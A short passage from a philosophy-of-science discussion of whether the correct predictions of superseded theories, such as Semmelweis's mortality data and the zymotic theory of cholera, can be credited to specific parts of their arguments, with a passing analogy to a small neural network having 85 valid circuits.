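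The threat is much smaller for verdicts that depend mainly on an intervention. Like the germ theory, any future theory of infection will have to explain why mortality in the First Clinic fell from 11.3% to 2.0%.

The question of which part of an argument led to its correct conclusion may have no single answer. Vickers notes that historians can reconstruct the same derivation in more than one way, and different versions may rely on different assumptions. This resembles the small network with 85 valid circuits. Tulodziecki says that the zymotic theory was too poorly defined for us to list its parts. A better theory of disease would not help in such cases, because the uncertainty is about how to describe the argument. Still, the people who used the zymotic theory were right to expect less cholera if they moved the sewage downstream of the water intakes.
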